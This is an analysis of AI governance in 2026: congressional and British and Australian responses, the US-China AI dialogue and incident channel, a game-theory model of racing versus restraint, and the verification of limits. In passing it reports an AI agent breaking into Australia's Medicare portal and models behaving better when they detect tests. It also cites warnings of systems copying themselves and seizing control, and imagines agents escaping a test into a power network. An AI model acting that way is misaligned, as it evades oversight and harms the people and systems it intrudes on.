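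More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose leaders come from both parties. The caucus plans to investigate incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. The new members of Congress will include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado. Legislators still disagree about whether federal rules should replace state ones, and some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

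Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats could try to match their bills to the legislative framework the White House published in March. According to the Associated Press, the framework covers children's safety, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. A law on those subjects would be easier for Trump to sign, but it might do nothing about loss of control.

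### How Britain and Australia responded

British ministers heard the same warnings but had no president opposing regulation. They were more willing to call for international action, at the Security Council and through the G20. At home, however, the government rejected a ban on superintelligence, and by September it had not introduced the binding rules Labour promised in 2024.

Governments have been slow to pass laws for reasons besides Trump's opposition. British ministers want economic growth from AI and fear falling behind. They also have less power over the most advanced models, since American companies build most of them.

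Australia had a more direct reason to act, because an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal in June. Australia signed the Finnish–Norwegian call eleven days after OpenAI reported the intrusion. The intrusion may have influenced that decision, but 19 other countries also signed, and most had not reported a similar attack.

### Why the order of events does not prove a cause

Trump signed the accord 17 days after Amodei's essay and 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Either could have influenced him, but so could the approaching election. Rugaber and colleagues described the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, which suggests that voters mattered. Amodei had also had dinner alone with Trump two days earlier. These possible influences overlapped, so the dates don't show how much each contributed.

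Work on some apparent policy responses began before the events that seem to have prompted them. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended, but legislators rarely write such a bill in ten days. Crowell & Moring also mention a June bill by Obernolte on frontier models.

The Justice Department's new "Super Intelligence Task Force" is a clearer example. The department announced it on 5 November, two days after the election, as a way to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The memo behind it dates from 13 October, according to The White Rabbit Report, so it was planned before the Republicans' defeat. Although some voters wanted stricter rules, under the memo the task force also takes over the work of an existing unit that challenged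 state AI laws, and is to advise on legislation that would promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

Pressure may have had an effect even though no new law passed. Without that pressure, Congress might have passed a weak federal law that overrode stronger state ones. There is no direct evidence that Congress would have done so, and such an effect is hard to detect.

The new Congress will allow a somewhat better comparison, because the majority will change while the president stays the same. If the House passes a strong safety bill in 2027 that Republican leaders would not have brought to a vote in 2026, the election will be a likely explanation. Another serious incident before then would make the election's effect harder to judge.

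## Whether the United States and China would cooperate

Even a strong American safety law would not stop Chinese companies from building what it forbade, so most plans for a coordinated response rely on an agreement between the United States and China. The two governments began 2026 without any official talks on AI. By the end of November they had a dialogue, a planned channel for reporting incidents and an unwritten understanding about military decisions, but they had not agreed to any limits or inspections.

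### China's official position

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It called for AI to stay under human control and supported talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. It also opposed "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI, an objection that could apply to American export controls.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly headquartered in Shanghai. The Chinese government also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the time. The plan treats the UN as the main channel for cooperation and devotes much of its text to helping poorer countries obtain AI. A year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

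After the September 2026 summit, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the new dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for AI governance and repeated that the UN should have a central role, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported. Trump's officials reject a central UN role, so the two governments are more likely to reach an agreement with each other than to accept one through the UN.

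Neither the 2023 initiative nor the 2025 plan is about AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to guard against risks. The phrase can mean AGI or general-purpose AI, so its use is poor evidence that Chinese leaders expect machines to match people.

Chinese officials have been clearer about loss of control. In 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from people. The 2025 edition made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance rather than law, but it describes the danger in much the same terms as Western campaigners do. Xi's phrase, "human control", is vaguer and could also refer to making chatbots follow censorship rules.

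China's leaders have not concluded that AI development should slow. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, China's leadership and state-backed media dismissed his warnings as "fearmongering" that would help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump called the same warnings a conspiracy that would help China.

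### From Geneva to Shenzhen

| Date | What happened | Level of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials held the first intergovernmental talks on AI, in Geneva | Dialogue |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Shared statement |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold AI talks | Promise of dialogue |
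| September 2026 | The governments set up a dialogue and agreed to create an incident channel | Dialogue and incident notice |
| 10 November 2026 | Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange testing methods | One government's expectation, which could lead to common testing standards |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi agreed, by Bessent's account, to keep humans involved in military decisions | Unwritten understanding, weaker than a shared statement |

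The United States and China both called the Geneva talks "constructive" (Xu and Yang 2024, *Talks open window for cooperation*), but they wanted different things from them. The American officials, from the National Security Council and the State Department, treated the meeting as a way to manage a dangerous technology. The foreign ministry led the Chinese side, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks more as part of stabilising the whole relationship.

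Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports that a Chinese press release that August pointed to a second round of talks. Those talks never took place. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the Geneva channel ended with the change of American administration, mainly because of how Washington had staffed it. The understanding on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi reached in Lima needed no office or budget to continue, but it gave neither government a way to check on the other.

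Talks resumed at a higher level in 2026. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who were already leading the trade negotiations, took charge of the AI talks as well. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry counts an exchange during their meetings of 20 to 23 September as the dialogue's first session. Some reports described the November talks as the first, but the White House also referred to a "next exchange", which implies an earlier one.

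The texts the two governments published in September are almost identical. Each provides for a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council wrote "in November 2026". The texts differ mainly in the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and announced that both leaders had agreed on the term, while the Chinese text used "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

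Neither text defines an incident or mentions AGI, testing or limits. Bessent went further, saying that future sessions might cover topics including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, so he at least considers loss of control a suitable subject for talks with China.

Trump was much less willing to share American technology or slow it down. After the summit he told reporters that the United States was leading by at least a year and said, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. This might help if an AI system caused a military accident, though the one-page Chinese account gave few details.

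In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. This was the nearest that either government came to the fourth level of commitment, common testing standards. But governments can compare methods without adopting the same ones or requiring companies to use them. At the Beijing summit in May, Bessent had also promised a protocol on best practices, meant to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting powerful models, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). Six months later, he was still describing exchanges as something the two sides expected to do.

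A week after the speech, the incident channel still had no public rules on who would staff it, what they would report or how the other side should respond. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also noted that China's public summary did not include Bessent's items on testing and human authority. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, a prompt call might prevent retaliation, but only if Chinese officials believed it.

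The Shenzhen understanding is even less definite. Bessent gave two versions of it in one interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. One was that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck on its own would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

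China's account of the meeting was broader. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Rediff (2026) printed the two accounts together, and only Bessent's mentions military decisions. The leaders may well have reached the understanding he described, but a future government would have no agreed wording to follow.

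### An illustration of the incentives

A simple example with invented numbers shows how a government's beliefs about the danger could affect its willingness to hold back. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 6 to each state, winning a race is worth 10, and a catastrophe is worth −30 to both.

If one state races while the other holds back, the racer wins unless its haste causes a catastrophe, which has probability *q*. Winning is worth 10 and a catastrophe −30, so racing alone is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 30*q* on average, or 10 − 40*q*. Mutual restraint is worth 6. If one state holds back, the other therefore does at least as well by holding back too when 6 ≥ 10 − 40*q*, which means *q* ≥ 0.10.

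A government that puts the risk at 5 percent would cheat even if it were certain that its rival was holding back, because racing alone is worth 8 to it and holding back together is worth 6. At 20 percent, racing alone is worth only 2, so it would rather hold back.

Whether it actually does so depends on what it expects from the other side. To show this, suppose also that falling behind is worth 0, that two racers have an equal chance of winning, and that the risk of catastrophe stays at 20 percent whether one state races or both do. The first state's average results are then:

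| First state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | −6 |
| Race | 2 | −2 |

Each government does better by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or races. Both would prefer mutual restraint, but they could end up racing because neither trusts the other. With these numbers, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If both governments put the risk of catastrophe at exactly 10 percent, each would need to be certain that the other would hold back. If they put the risk at 30 percent, each would need to be only about 30 percent confident.

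Inspection can supply some of that confidence. Suppose each side would catch the other's cheating four times in five, early enough to join the race on equal terms. At a 20 percent risk, a government would need only 10 percent confidence in its rival instead of 50. Inspection would help even at a 5 percent risk. A cheat would usually end up in an equal race, so cheating on a rival that held back would be worth 4.2, less than the 6 from mutual restraint.

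These results depend on how much each government values winning. If winning were worth 20, as it might be if AGI brought lasting dominance, the threshold for *q* would rise from 10 to 28 percent. So a government that came to believe AGI was both more powerful and more dangerous could become either more or less willing to hold back.

DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reported that Trump dismisses warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax". His estimate of *q* in this example is presumably low, so verification would have to ensure that cheating brought no advantage. If both governments shared the campaigners' fears, verification would mainly have to reassure them.

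Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a different choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, teams cannot agree to stop, and each decides how many precautions to take, which slow it down. The team with the highest skill minus precautions wins, and a disaster is more likely the fewer precautions the winner took. The model also includes "enmity", or how much a team minds a rival winning safely.

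Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by 0.3 on a scale where full precautions would set a team back by 1. If each would mind losing to the other as much as it would mind a disaster, the leader can take only 30 percent of full precautions before its rival has a reason to cut corners and overtake it, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If they minded losing half as much, the leader could take 60 percent, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40 percent.

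This model gives some support to the American case for leadership, since a country with a large lead can be careful without falling behind. But chip controls that lengthen the lead may also increase enmity, which raises the risk again. Surprisingly, disaster can also become more likely in the model when teams know more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind has more reason to take risks. Inspectors should therefore try to show that a state is keeping its promises without revealing how close it is to winning.

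### What the two governments could check

The limits that would be easiest to check concern large buildings and equipment. Limits on software and decisions are much harder to verify.

| Possible limit | Could a rival check it in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| No new data centres above a very large size | Mostly, using satellite images, power use and intelligence |
| A cap on each country's total stock of AI chips | Only roughly, because chips can be smuggled, rented abroad or made at home |
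| A cap on the computation in each training run | Not reliably without inspectors on site or new monitoring equipment |
| Tests before a model's public release | Partly: the release is visible, but the quality of the tests is not |
| No use of AI to automate AI research inside companies | Hardly at all |
| A human decision before every military attack | Hardly at all |

Chips are difficult to count even when the United States is trying to control their export. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Software that Nvidia developed in 2025 can indicate which country a chip is in, but customers decide whether to install it.

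A count of chips inside China would also have missed the chips that Chinese companies rented in foreign data centres, a practice the American rule of 16 November tries to prevent. Bessent said that month that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own. Inspectors would increasingly need access to Chinese factories as well as American sales records.

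Inspectors who found every chip would still have to learn what each one was doing. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describe six ways to check large-scale training and use of AI. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as protected whistleblowers. To cheat, a state would have to defeat several of these at once. Baker and colleagues thought that states could "eventually" verify such rules, but noted that nobody had yet built or properly tested much of the equipment.

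Inspectors on site could check some training runs sooner, as Scher and colleagues propose in their draft treaty. They would have to see enough to recognise a forbidden run without learning the company's secrets. Some inspectors would spy, and each government would suspect the other's inspectors of doing so.

Another weakness of rules about tests is that models can behave better when they detect a test. If the two governments exchanged methods, as Bessent expects, they could at least learn which tests models are best at detecting. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, EconoTimes reported.

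AI research inside companies would be even harder to check. Agents that improve an AI model can run in the same data centre as agents that answer customers' emails, and satellite images cannot show the difference.

The Shenzhen understanding would be almost as difficult to verify, because an officer who approves every machine recommendation within two seconds is still technically involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders could come to depend on such recommendations under the pressure of war unless governments clearly defined which decisions people had to make. An article from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends that the two sides agree on red lines instead. Retired officers and scholars could keep discussing those lines when official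 talks stop.

If the two governments wanted a verified limit soon, a cap on the largest new data centres would be the most practical option. Existing centres would keep running and algorithms could keep improving, so the cap might slow progress towards AGI without preventing it.

### Reasons to expect more than dialogue

The two leaders made quick progress in 2026, considering how little they started with. They met three times that year and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Bessent and He Lifeng also have far more authority than the officials who met in Geneva. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the Republicans' midterm defeat had not changed Trump's basic approach to China.

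Some AI dangers threaten both governments in the same way. Neither gains if a criminal group uses a model to design a biological weapon, or if an uncontrolled agent damages a bank that does business in both countries. An agreement on such cases would not require either side to give up its lead. Xiao (2026), deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

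The United States and China have held talks on avoiding accidents between their ships and aircraft since 1998, under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, uses these talks as a model for AI. They conclude that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical value. But China cancelled the maritime talks in 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. A channel meant for emergencies would be much less useful if either government closed it whenever relations were bad.

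### Reasons to doubt it

Each side has explained the talks as a sign of the other's weakness. In May, Bessent said China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. A government that believes its own explanation will wait for the other to make concessions.

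The dispute over chips could also end the cooperation. China opposed the American rule of 16 November and threatened countermeasures no more than three days before the leaders met. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* suggests Xi welcomed Trump so warmly partly to stop further restrictions. If so, promises about AI safety may have been useful to him for reasons largely unrelated to safety. The Tsinghua and Fudan scholars' optimism is also weak evidence of what Xi would sign.

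Trade negotiators put in charge of the AI talks could reach the American and Chinese leaders quickly, but they could also use the talks as a bargaining chip. The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027. Brookings recommends keeping export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the AI talks, and sending technical experts along with senior officials. It also advises against negotiating an agreement like an arms control treaty, and prefers a modest exchange of technical practices.

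That advice is sensible if the aim is to keep the talks going. But it would seriously hinder advocates of a treaty, because chips are both the subject of the trade dispute and the easiest thing for inspectors to count. China is unlikely to accept a cap on its computing power while it suspects the United States wants to hold it back anyway. American officials say their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

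Another serious incident could change these calculations, particularly if it harmed both countries and neither could blame the other. Without one, the two governments are most likely to agree on what counts as a reportable incident, name officials to take calls about incidents, and exchange some testing methods. Neither country would fall behind in the race by taking these steps. If the two governments cannot agree even on when to warn each other, they are very unlikely to accept inspectors.
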